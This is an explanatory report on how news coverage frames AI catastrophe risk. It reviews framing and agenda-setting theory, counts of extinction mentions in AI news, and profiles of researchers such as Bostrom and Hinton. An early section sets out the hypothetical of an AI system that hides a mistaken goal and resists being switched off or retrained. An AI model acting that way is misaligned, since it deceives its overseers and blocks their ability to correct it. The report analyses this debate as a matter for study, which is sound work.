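# How News Media Cover AI Catastrophe Risk as a Political and Policy Issue

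## What is the warning, and what does it mean to say that news frames it?

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's future prospects. Some AI researchers, company leaders and campaigners warn of catastrophe, others in the same field reject the warning, and journalists have to decide what kind of story it is. They have written it as a story about unusual people, a contest between candidates and donors, a question of law, and a strange belief. That decision matters a good deal because few readers can check the warning for themselves.

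### The warning and the doubts

Engineers build a modern AI system by training it, adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. People who give the warning argue that this leaves the engineers unsure what the system has learned to pursue. A wrong goal that is a nuisance in a weak system could be fatal in one more capable than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or retrains it, so such a system would have a reason to hide the mismatch and resist correction, and people might fail to stop it. Catastrophe could also come from a system that does exactly what it is told, if the person instructing it wants to build a pathogen or seize a country.

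Some of the people who give the warning have strong credentials, some have a financial stake in AI, and some have both. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many academics in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, a leading academic voice, is the most cited computer scientist of all time, according to CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that developers of the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced his post along with warnings from other employees of the big laboratories. In the same week, Paul Christiano,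 co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Some of those who give the warning also state a probability that AI will lead to extinction or a comparable disaster. Insiders call this number p(doom), and it makes an easy headline. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) led with one Anthropic safety researcher's figure for the next ten years. Other evidence of expert opinion is broader but less specific to extinction. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), Sandle reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher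 could want that because of job losses or cyberattacks, so a reporter who cites the survey as evidence that most of them fear extinction is reading too much into it.

Doubters dispute different steps in the argument. Yann LeCun, who is called a "godfather of AI" along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has argued for years that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not give a machine a desire to dominate anyone. In his view, engineers would build in the goals and safeguards, much as they learned to make jet engines safe. Improvements in language models weaken his first argument but not his second. The disagreement about goals is probably the central one, and it depends on whether developers will find and fix a wrong goal before a system is capable enough to stop them.

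Other doubters object that there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability, so a figure like 10% is a hunch. Some suspect that the warning is a sales tactic, because describing a product as powerful enough to end the world could attract investors. Coxon anticipated this suspicion in the post, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Others hold that attention to AI catastrophe risk reduces concern about harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions or surveillance. This last claim, the distraction hypothesis, concerns audiences as well as AI, and researchers can test it without settling whether the warning is true.

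### Frames

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. This is more precise than the everyday use of "frame", which often means only "slant". Framing can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the Cold War, in which reporters treated a distant civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, judged it as atheistic aggression and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

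A single sentence about AI can perform all four framing functions: "Companies greedy for market share are releasing systems they cannot control, and Congress should make them stop." The problem is uncontrolled systems, the cause is competition, the judgment is that the companies are greedy, and the remedy is a law. Most sentences in a news story perform none of these functions, and Entman notes that a whole story may perform only one or two.

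What a reporter leaves out matters as much as what they include. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same option as letting 400 people die, 22 percent chose it. The outcome was the same, but each description mentioned only the survivors or only the deaths, and most people did not work out the other number for themselves.

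Entman concludes that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting, including quoting opponents, and still leave most readers with one interpretation, because scattered contrary facts do not add up to a rival account. Quoting one sceptical professor late in a story about extinction does not give readers the sceptics' case, just as a worried professor at the end of a story about AI profits does little to convey the warning. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers absorbed it, since they bring their own beliefs to what they read.

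### Agenda-setting

Framing is how reporters present an issue, while agenda-setting is the effect of how much they cover it on how important people think it is. The founding study of agenda-setting is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, published in 1972. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, the two researchers interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly committed to a candidate. They asked the voters what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political news in the newspapers, magazines and network broadcasts that those voters used. The prominence of the main issues in the news and their importance to the voters had a correlation of .967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

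That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares voters as a group with the media as a group, over a handful of issues, at one moment. Editors might have been following public concern, or editors and voters might both have been following events. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations were consistent with agenda-setting but did not prove it. The study's lasting idea is a distinction they took from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. It would be agenda-setting, for example, if a month of daily extinction stories led more people to name AI as a top national problem without leading more of them to believe that extinction is likely.

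The distinction between agenda-setting and framing has since blurred. Agenda-setting researchers moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of particular attributes of an issue. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw acknowledged in *Agenda-Setting Research* (2004) that this brings their field close to the study of framing. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applies both ideas to AI, examining which risks outlets choose to report and how outlets of the left and right describe them. It also cites a test from political science for when an issue has become politicised: people must take opposing positions on it, the media must cover it intensively, and the public must feel that it matters. A resignation that fills the news for a week can meet the second condition without meeting the other two.

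### Issue frames and strategy frames

Once an issue reaches a legislature or a campaign, reporters can cover its substance or the political contest over it. An issue frame focuses on the problem, the proposed measure and its likely effects: "The bill would require companies to report serious AI accidents within three days." A strategy frame, often called horse-race coverage, focuses on who is winning, who is paying and what tactics they use: "The bill's sponsor needs four more votes, and the industry has bought airtime in all four districts."

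The contrast owes much to Cappella and Jamieson's 1997 book *Spiral of Cynicism*, which compared how audiences responded to the two kinds of reporting on a Philadelphia mayoral race and the national debate over health care reform. The book concluded that strategy coverage makes people more cynical, because it attributes whatever a politician does to self-interest, and that cynical citizens then withdraw. Their earlier article, *News Frames, Political Cynicism, and Media Cynicism* (1996), described the effect more cautiously, as activating cynicism "if not creating" it.

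Other scholars are less sure. Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese (2011), in *The framing of politics as strategy and game*, reviewed the research and found experiments that support the cynicism claim, but also studies in which the drama of a race raised interest in politics. One problem is that researchers have measured different things. Some ask which frame dominates a story and others ask only whether the strategy frame appears in it, so two teams could read the same hundred articles and report very different shares. Some also separate a game frame (polls, winners and losers) from a strategy frame (motives and tactics), and suspect that only the strategy frame causes cynicism. This report follows the more common usage, in which "strategy frame" covers both.

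Reporters have decent reasons for writing this way. Aalberg and colleagues point out that a story about the race is quick to produce on deadline, costs less than research into a complicated policy, and lets a journalist look independent of the campaigns without taking a side. These reasons apply even more strongly to AI catastrophe risk, where the substance is technical and the experts disagree. The habit is also old. In the 1968 coverage that McCombs and Shaw coded, analysis of the campaign itself, including whether the candidate could win, took up 25 percent of the major items about Nixon and 35 percent of those about George Wallace.

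### Hallin's three spheres

Both kinds of political story assume that the subject deserves a debate. Journalists decide whether it does beforehand, and Daniel Hallin described how in *The Uncensored War*, a 1986 study of American reporting on Vietnam. He sorted political views into three regions, drawn as circles one inside another. *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), an essay on press critic Jay Rosen's blog PressThink, quotes Hallin's descriptions of the regions.

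The sphere of consensus is at the centre, where journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel no duty to find an opponent. A reporter covering AI-generated images of child abuse, for example, does not look for someone who supports them. The next sphere out, legitimate controversy, covers elections and legislative debates, where the norms of balance apply. A story that quotes one senator for and one against testing AI systems before release belongs there. The sphere of deviance lies outside both and contains people and views that journalists and the political mainstream consider "unworthy of being heard". Reporters either ignore these views or present them as unacceptable or absurd, as in "The group's members, who think a computer will murder them, meet on Thursdays."

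Views can move between spheres, usually without anyone announcing it. The PressThink essay argues that a presidential candidate can pull an issue into legitimate controversy just by talking about it, and that journalists can put an issue in the wrong sphere, as many did when they treated the case for invading Iraq as settled. They could easily misplace AI catastrophe risk too, since those who warn of it include both prize-winning scientists and people whom opponents dismiss as "doomers".

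### One resignation, four openings

An invented example shows how widely these choices can vary. Suppose that Dana Whitlock, a safety researcher, resigns from an AI company called Corvane on a Monday. On Wednesday the state senate will debate a bill requiring AI companies to admit outside inspectors before releasing a new system. Whitlock says that Corvane's own tests missed dangerous behaviour and that AI could kill everyone within ten years. Four reporters have all of these facts, and each writes a different first sentence.

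> *Profile:* Dana Whitlock has stopped paying into a pension, and on Monday she stopped going to work.

> *Strategy:* On Monday, supporters of the state's AI bill got the defector they had been hoping for, two days before a debate in which neither side is sure of its votes.

> *Policy:* A bill that reaches the senate on Wednesday would let outside inspectors examine powerful AI systems before their release. A researcher who quit Corvane on Monday says the company's own testing shows that it needs this check.

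> *Strange belief:* The small and fervent circle of people who expect a machine to exterminate humanity welcomed another convert this week.

The openings don't contradict each other, but each leaves the reader with a different question. The profile makes the reader wonder what sort of person lives like this, and perhaps whether she is all right. After the strategy opening, the reader wonders who gains from the timing and whether the bill will pass. The policy opening raises the question of whether inspectors would catch what Corvane's staff missed, and at what cost. The last opening makes the reader wonder how anybody comes to believe such a thing, which implies that the belief is false.

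In Entman's terms, only the policy opening offers both a problem (dangerous behaviour that company tests miss) and a remedy (inspection). It is also the only one that gives an opponent of the bill something to rebut, for instance by arguing that inspectors would know less than the company does. The strange-belief opening doesn't help the sceptics either, though it may look like their story. It is about converts, so it leaves out LeCun's objection, which concerns how machines acquire goals.

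A first sentence does not bind the rest of the article. The profile writer might spend the next thousand words on what Whitlock saw in the test results, and the policy writer might never explain why anyone fears extinction in the first place. So it helps to put the same questions to a whole story, and four of them recur below wherever a single article gets a close reading:

1. What event prompted the story?
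2. Does the reporter state the argument well enough for someone to test it?
3. Who answers it?
4. Does the story name a public decision, such as a law, a vote or a budget?

The event matters because it shapes the story before the reporter makes any conscious choice. A resignation tends to lead to a profile, and a vote to a head count. On the second question, whether someone could check the claim, "AI could kill everyone" fails, while "Corvane's tests missed this behaviour, and outside inspectors would have found it" passes. A researcher may answer the warning with a reason, a company spokesman may answer with a prepared line, or nobody may answer. How much space an answer deserves is the separate problem of false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Readers learn from the public decision whether they or their representatives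 can act on the warning.

The questions are a reading aid, not a validated measure. Nobody has checked whether two readers would answer them the same way for the same article. Adding up the answers would not produce a quality score, since even a good forty-word bulletin would do badly on most of the questions.

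## How much of AI news is about catastrophe, and what tone does it take?

Catastrophe takes up a small part of AI news, at least in the years that researchers have counted. The widest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found talk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation in about 7% of the articles that reported some harm or risk from AI. Researchers agree less about tone. Some found growing alarm after the launch of ChatGPT, others found caution, and one found that language about AI's future became more hopeful. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which months and outlets each team read and what it counted as alarm.

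Most of this evidence comes from content analysis, in which people or software systematically label many news items to measure what they contain. The newest article in any sample is from 2024, so the figures describe coverage well before the wave of extinction stories in September 2026.

### When the coverage grew

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than they are. That October Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. These warnings did not immediately lead to much more AI coverage. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*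 that a newspaper database lists with AI as a main subject. The number stayed minimal from 2010 to 2015, climbed from about 2016 to a peak in 2019, and then fell.

Other researchers put the take-off a little earlier. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed the older studies and dated it to between 2014 and 2016. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, cite research finding that media interest nearly quadrupled from 2010 to 2015. These accounts are compatible, since media interest started so low that it was still low after nearly quadrupling. None of them shows that Hawking or Musk caused the growth. Self-driving cars and the March 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over a Go champion are at least as plausible causes.

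The big jump in AI coverage came after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Sanguinetti and Palomo collected AI headlines from ten European and American newspapers and found 273 in the six months before the release and 1,409 in the six months after. Ryazanov and colleagues gathered 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited free news sites over the same twelve months. Their abstract describes a tenfold rise in attention, but their monthly averages, 132 articles before and 842 after, show a rise of a little over sixfold. They searched through Google, which may favour recent pages, so even sixfold could be slightly too high.

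This growth began before the two famous open letters of 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The one-sentence extinction statement followed on May 30. In Sanguinetti and Palomo's sample, the monthly number of AI headlines rose from 44 in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023, growing every month in between. The pause letter may have added to the later part of that rise, but it can't have started it. The extinction statement could have had little effect on either before-and-after sample, because both end on May 31, one day after its release.

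None of these studies gives a separate article count for either letter or for the warnings of 2014 and 2015. They also give none for later events that put extinction in the news, such as Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Vicsek and colleagues' series runs to the end of 2024 and shows a sharp surge in 2023, but it counts all AI articles, regardless of topic.

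### The 27-country count

The 27-country study offers the best estimate of how often AI news mentions catastrophe, and that estimate depends on several filters. Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, for 41 terms including "artificial intelligence", "deepfake" and "driverless car". The search returned 1,218,058 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only articles from national outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias Fact Check had rated, which left 163,314 links. Their software retrieved the text of 42,853 articles, about 26% of the links.

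The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI on people or society and to summarize each negative impact in one sentence. This yielded 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, with almost perfect agreement. They then used GPT-4o to sort the rest, assigning each impact to one category. The existential category covers the "potential extinction of humanity or collapse of human civilization" because of AI.

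| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job losses, deception, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.29% | abusive or sexual images, help with weapons |
| Existential | 7.24% | extinction, collapse of civilisation |
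| Environmental | 1.86% | energy and water use, mining |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several risks. Existential risk comes up in roughly 1,180 articles, about four times as many as environmental harm does. But the 16,312 articles include only those that report something bad about AI. Existential risk comes up in less than 3% of all 42,853 retrieved articles, many of which are about new products or company results.

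The ranking that places existential risk fifth out of six excludes six other categories, some of them large, because GPT-4o recognised them poorly. Among all twelve categories, existential risk ranks ninth by number of impacts, with 1,647, or about 3.5% of the total.

The definition also covers only part of AI catastrophe risk. In this scheme, a story about a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon falls under content safety, and one about a government using AI to entrench itself falls under societal risks. Some stories like these describe possible catastrophes, so 7% probably understates how often catastrophe in the broad sense comes up. But a single sentence is enough for an article to count, so a long investigation into extinction risk and a business story that mentions Musk's fears in its last paragraph have equal weight. The share of articles mainly about extinction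 must therefore be lower than 7%.

GPT-4o's labelling errors also affect the 7% figure. In the hand-coded sample, it found 95% of the existential impacts, but the researchers judged that a quarter of the impacts it labelled existential were something else. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the true share would be nearer 6%. That correction is rough because only 38 of the 1,060 summaries were existential. The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper's appendix, also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the text of the ethics category into the wrong place. The model still found nearly all the hand-coded cases, so presumably either it relied on the category's name or the error is only in the printed version.

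Allaham and colleagues call existential risk a "small but not entirely insignificant part" of AI reporting, and see little sign that the news media gave in to doomsday rhetoric. That seems fair for 2022 to 2024, when job losses, privacy and discrimination each came up more often than extinction.

### Differences between countries and between left and right

In the 27-country sample, the share for existential risk was highest in Europe, at 9.0%, with a similar level in the Middle East (here, Israel and Turkey). It was 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about negative impacts, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, at 2.4% compared with 0.7%. Some of the most striking figures come from small samples. For example, existential risk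 reached 23.1% in right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but these outlets supplied only a marginal part of the sample from those countries.

In another study covering the same period, Allaham and colleagues found 12,385 articles reporting negative impacts of AI in news from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They sorted the impacts into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Coverage differed a good deal between countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 38.0% of the British ones, against 31.1% of the American ones. The researchers suggest that local politics, such as the legacy of apartheid in South Africa, explains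 some of these differences, but say they lack the local expertise to be sure.

The repository has no separate category for extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". That domain accounted for 20.0% of the American articles, but the figure is not a measure of interest in extinction because the domain also includes chatbots that work badly.

Within that domain, American outlets on the left and right wrote about nearly opposite problems. Right-leaning outlets focused on systems capable enough to cause mass harm, with phrases about AI annihilating humankind or people losing control over civilisation. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that aren't capable or robust enough, such as a ChatGPT with crude guardrails that anyone can break. People who warn of catastrophe often worry about both problems, since an unreliable safeguard is more dangerous on a powerful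 system.

Right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets also disagree about who is misusing AI and who suffers from it. From 2022 to 2024, misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% from left-leaning ones, and discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% and 24.9% respectively. On the right, these stories often concerned governments making AI "woke", or Google's Gemini depicting the American founding fathers as people of colour. On the left, they concerned far-right conspiracy theories, mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a facial recognition error. Allaham and colleagues found no comparable partisan language in coverage of AI safety, so the two sides were not yet treating extinction as a partisan issue.

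These comparisons call for some caution. Only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or about 460, came from right-leaning outlets. The significance tests also treat every article as independent, but articles from the same website tend to resemble each other, so a few sites that publish many articles could produce much of the difference.

"Right-leaning" is also a loose label, because a business newspaper and a populist website can both be to the right of the *New York Times* and raise very different concerns about AI. Vicsek and colleagues describe the *Wall Street Journal* as further right than the *Times* and the *Washington Post*, and in the year before ChatGPT its AI coverage was by far the most positive of the three. Costs outweighed benefits in 27% of its AI articles, compared with 43% in the *Times* and 50% in the *Post*.

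### What the samples miss

Both studies by Allaham and colleagues include only articles that their software could open. In the six-country study, it retrieved 31,252 of 178,172 links (17.5%). Paywalls, registration pages and dead links blocked the rest, so the results describe news that is free to read.

This could bias the figure for existential risk in either direction. Subscription newspapers can afford specialist reporters, who may write more about the arguments for catastrophe, while free sites need clicks, which headlines about extinction attract. The three papers that Vicsek and colleagues examined all charge readers, and only a few of the 208 articles they coded mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. That might mean relying on free news overstates the overall share, but the articles date from 2021 and 2022, before the warnings of 2023. Older pages have also had more time to disappear,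 so dead links could tilt the samples towards later articles, which were published when extinction was in the news more often.

The restriction to English does more damage to the international comparison. The 27-country sample includes 253 articles from Germany, 217 from France, 26 from Italy and six from Iceland, all from outlets that publish in English and so reach only some of the local public. The United States, India and the United Kingdom together supply about two-thirds of the articles, and Latin America supplies none. German-language newspapers could cover extinction risk entirely differently, and this sample would not show it.

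Classification by language model also introduces errors. Researchers often summarise a classifier's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its labels that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. GPT-4o averaged 0.90 across the seven domains of the six-country study but only 0.60 across the finer scheme of the 27-country study, although existential risk, at 0.84, was one of its better categories there. Of the 97 summaries in the hand-coded sample that described no harm, it identified only about 5% and assigned most of the rest to some risk. Vague remarks about AI may therefore have inflated several categories.

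Neither study measured what journalists thought of the risk. GPT-4o had instructions to list every negative impact in an article, so a column that quoted an extinction warning to ridicule it would probably have counted as reporting existential risk. The 7% figure therefore doesn't show whether journalists take the danger seriously or have been too quick to believe in it.

### Is the tone alarmed?

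The largest apparent conflict over tone is between Vicsek and colleagues, who found caution, and Ryazanov and colleagues, who found a shift towards alarm. They differ mostly because they studied different periods. Vicsek and colleagues published in 2026, but the 208 articles they studied closely date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables. Of the articles, 46% gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its drawbacks, and 37% did the reverse. The most common complaint, in 53%, was that AI did not work very well. About 9% raised unforeseen risks or runaway development. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and usually in criticism of people who exaggerated their importance.

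Journalists had little reason to fear that AI would take over the world while it seemed clumsy, and ChatGPT made it seem much less so. Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They used a tool from linguistics called a semantic frame, which is a standard situation that a word calls to mind. The word "warning", for example, implies a speaker, a topic and usually a message. These frames have little to do with Entman's. Software labelled them in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers selected the situations related to danger.

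After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Total coverage also grew sharply, so the number of such articles rose from about 300 to about 2,260. Warnings became three times as common relative to other situations. Two researchers also read 400 of the danger sentences. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%.

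The language became more alarmed, but not mainly about catastrophe. The researchers' list of dangerous situations includes theft, arrest and attack, and when they read the sentences, they attributed much of the change to particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of those may well be extinction warnings shortened to a phrase like "the dangers of AI". Mentions of artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that many extinction arguments assume, stayed at about 1.9% of AI articles. But the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, so somebody who reads the news in general would have met the idea far more often.

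Differences between outlets explain another part of the disagreement. Sanguinetti and Palomo measured "AI anxiety" in headlines with an index that rose by about 11% after ChatGPT's release. It rose by 61% in the five regional newspapers but fell by 7% in the five national ones, which included the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. They argue that newsrooms which had neglected AI, such as those of the *Münchner Merkur* and the *Manchester Evening News*, had no experience to draw on when demand for stories about it suddenly grew.

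That explanation is plausible, but the regional figure is shaky. The growth rates they report imply only about 100 regional headlines in the first six months, and 79 of them came from *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest paper in the study. When less calm papers began to cover AI, the regional average may have jumped simply because the mix of papers had changed. They discuss separate increases for four regional papers, none of which reached 61%, and acknowledge that the small regional samples may have distorted the results.

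The index is also based on a particular view of AI. A headline scores higher if AI is the grammatical subject, if the verb is one normally used for people, if it refers to the future, if it names few people or places, or if it mentions a scenario such as AI escaping human control. "Will AI outsmart us all?" would score well above "Vigo hospital tests software for reading scans". Sanguinetti and Palomo designed it this way because they think anxiety comes from a mistaken picture of AI as an independent alien force. Someone who thinks loss of control is a real possibility would consider some high-scoring headlines accurate. The index can show that headlines moved closer to the "alien" picture, but not that they became less true. Its components are also only loosely related, with a reliability score of 0.587, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

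Over a longer period the change in tone looks slight. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* is a master's thesis in which Paluch (2026) used software to score how positive or negative the wording was in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The tone became slightly more negative, at about the same rate in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, although Paluch had predicted it would become more positive. Meanwhile, language about the future became more positive, especially in centrist outlets. This pattern could arise if reporters wrote gloomily about current problems such as deepfakes and hopefully about future benefits such as new medicines.

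Paluch compared the month before ChatGPT's release with the month after it and found no reliable overall change in tone, though tone improved more in left-leaning and centrist outlets than in right-leaning ones. This does not contradict Ryazanov and colleagues, because Paluch's period ended three months before the pause letter, while theirs ran into the spring of 2023, when the letter and other prominent warnings came out. They also measured danger words specifically, whereas a general tone score lets a warning and a compliment in the same article cancel out.

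Researchers who read articles closely, instead of scoring them, disagree over whether journalists hyped AI. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) blames a "media frenzy" and prominent technology figures for the hype around chatbots. The study's sources included *New York Times* articles that Bareis dates to between November 2022 and August 2024. João Magalhães and Rik Smit read articles from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. They found more tension than hype, according to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their article in *Digital Journalism*.

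Some of this trouble arises because scholars define "hype" differently. Vicsek and colleagues use the word only for rising attention combined with grand positive claims, but they note that other scholars include dystopian fears. Under the broader definition, a front-page extinction warning is hype, and a month of such warnings would count as a frenzy even if every article were hostile to the AI companies. None of that coverage would be hype under the narrower definition.

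Magalhães and Smit found what they call "open-ended technological inevitability" in all three newspapers. Journalists presented AI's impact as unavoidable but left open whether it would be good or bad, and all three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. This helps explain why scores for tone conflict, because the same story can include both a cure for cancer and the end of the world. Magalhães criticises this framing for serving the big technology companies, and thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology outright. The pause letter only partly fits the pattern. It described dangers on a vast scale, but its signatories also asked companies to stop, which would make no sense if AI's development were unavoidable.

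### What remains unmeasured

All of these samples end by December 2024, and most end earlier, so they can't show whether extinction's share of AI news grew in 2025 or how large it was in September 2026. The number of extinction stories people remember isn't a safe guide either, because the share could have fallen even as that number rose if coverage of investment, jobs and new products grew faster.

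Even for the years they cover, the samples come mostly from newspapers and news websites, so television, radio and podcasts are largely missing. The large counts treat all mentions equally, regardless of where they appear in an article or what the writer thinks of the idea. Horvathova's 2024 dissertation at the London School of Economics focused entirely on existential risk in UK news and examined whose perspectives the coverage promoted or marginalised. But it was a close reading of selected articles, so it cannot show what percentage of AI news is about existential risk.

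A better count would not be especially difficult. Researchers could correct the definition in the instructions and run the 27-country procedure on articles from 2025 and 2026. People could then code a few hundred of the existential articles for whether extinction is the main subject or a passing remark, and whether the writer explains the argument, merely reports that someone believes it, or dismisses it.

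## How do profiles portray the researchers who warn of catastrophe?

Reading a few articles closely can show how writers treat the argument for catastrophe, which the large samples could not. It cannot show how common each treatment is. Profiles are a good place to look because they are where a belief is hardest to separate from the person who holds it.

A profile focuses on one person or a small circle. The writer visits, describes the room, recounts the subject's life and lets them talk. The writer presents ideas as the subject's views, often after the reader has formed an impression of the subject. A profile of an engineer who found a crack in a bridge might spend only two paragraphs on the crack, whereas a news story about the crack would give the engineer's name and job title and quote them once.

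Editors have an obvious reason to cover AI catastrophe risk through profiles. The risk has produced few visible events, so reporters have little to describe that compares with the wreckage and survivors of a flood. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe rests on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet and on laboratory tests that few readers could interpret. Someone who has quit a job over that reasoning is much easier to write about, because a reporter can describe what they look like, where they live and when they resigned.

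The researchers have their own reasons to agree to profiles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who more or less invented the field of AI safety, at first resisted one because he thinks rational people should care about ideas rather than personalities. He agreed partly because he hoped to win people to his cause, according to Kevin Roose's September 2025 article in the *New York Times*, which DT Next also ran as *DoomsdAI*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute advertised the *New Yorker*'s profile of him on its website and mentioned that the writer had been nominated for a National Magazine Award for profile writing.

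### Five profiles

That *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, is the oldest of five American articles that show how much such profiles vary. Khatchadourian (2015) visited Bostrom in Oxford after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a best-seller. In May 2023, Cade Metz reported for the *Times* that Geoffrey Hinton was leaving Google. *O.K., Doomer* (Marantz, 2024), also in the *New Yorker*, is about Katja Grace, lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Impacts, and the circle of worried people around her in Berkeley. Roose wrote the other two articles, one on Daniel Kokotajlo and a later one on Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had just published a forecast called *AI 2027* when Roose covered him in an April 2025 column, which also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

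These five are not a representative sample. Two publications ran all of them, one reporter wrote two, and Metz's article is really a news report built around an interview. They are no guide to television or the tabloids. The four reading questions get these answers:

| Subject | What prompted the story? | Is the argument testable as stated? | Who answers it? | Which public decision does it name? |
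|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | A best-selling book | Yes, at length, though without dates | Several named AI researchers | None; research grants come closest |
| Hinton, 2023 | A resignation | Barely; it gets three sentences | Unnamed "other experts"; Google, with a prepared statement | A proposed six-month pause; global regulation, without details |
| Grace and her circle, 2024 | No single event | Partly | Her guests, an economist, accelerationists, critics of the industry | An executive order, a Senate forum, a bill on nuclear launches |
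| Kokotajlo, 2025 | A published forecast | Yes for AI's abilities, no for why it would kill anyone | The head of an AI laboratory; Roose | None |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | A new book | In outline | Roose | An international treaty and controls on AI chips |

Marantz's article has the most domestic detail, such as dinner parties, and also the most coverage of government. He mentions a White House order requiring companies to inform the government before creating a model above a certain size. He also describes a Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked each person for their p(doom).

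### First impressions

Khatchadourian begins with Bostrom's book. The first paragraph introduces the feared outcome, extinction, and how it would come about, through an "intelligence explosion" in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. Khatchadourian then turns to supporters and critics. Bostrom himself first appears more than a thousand words later, at two in the afternoon, on his way to make a vegetable smoothie that he calls his elixir.

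Metz describes Hinton's achievements before his warning, so readers first learn why his opinion might matter. The first paragraph explains that Hinton and two students created the intellectual foundation of today's AI systems, and the second reports that he now thinks AI companies are "racing toward danger".

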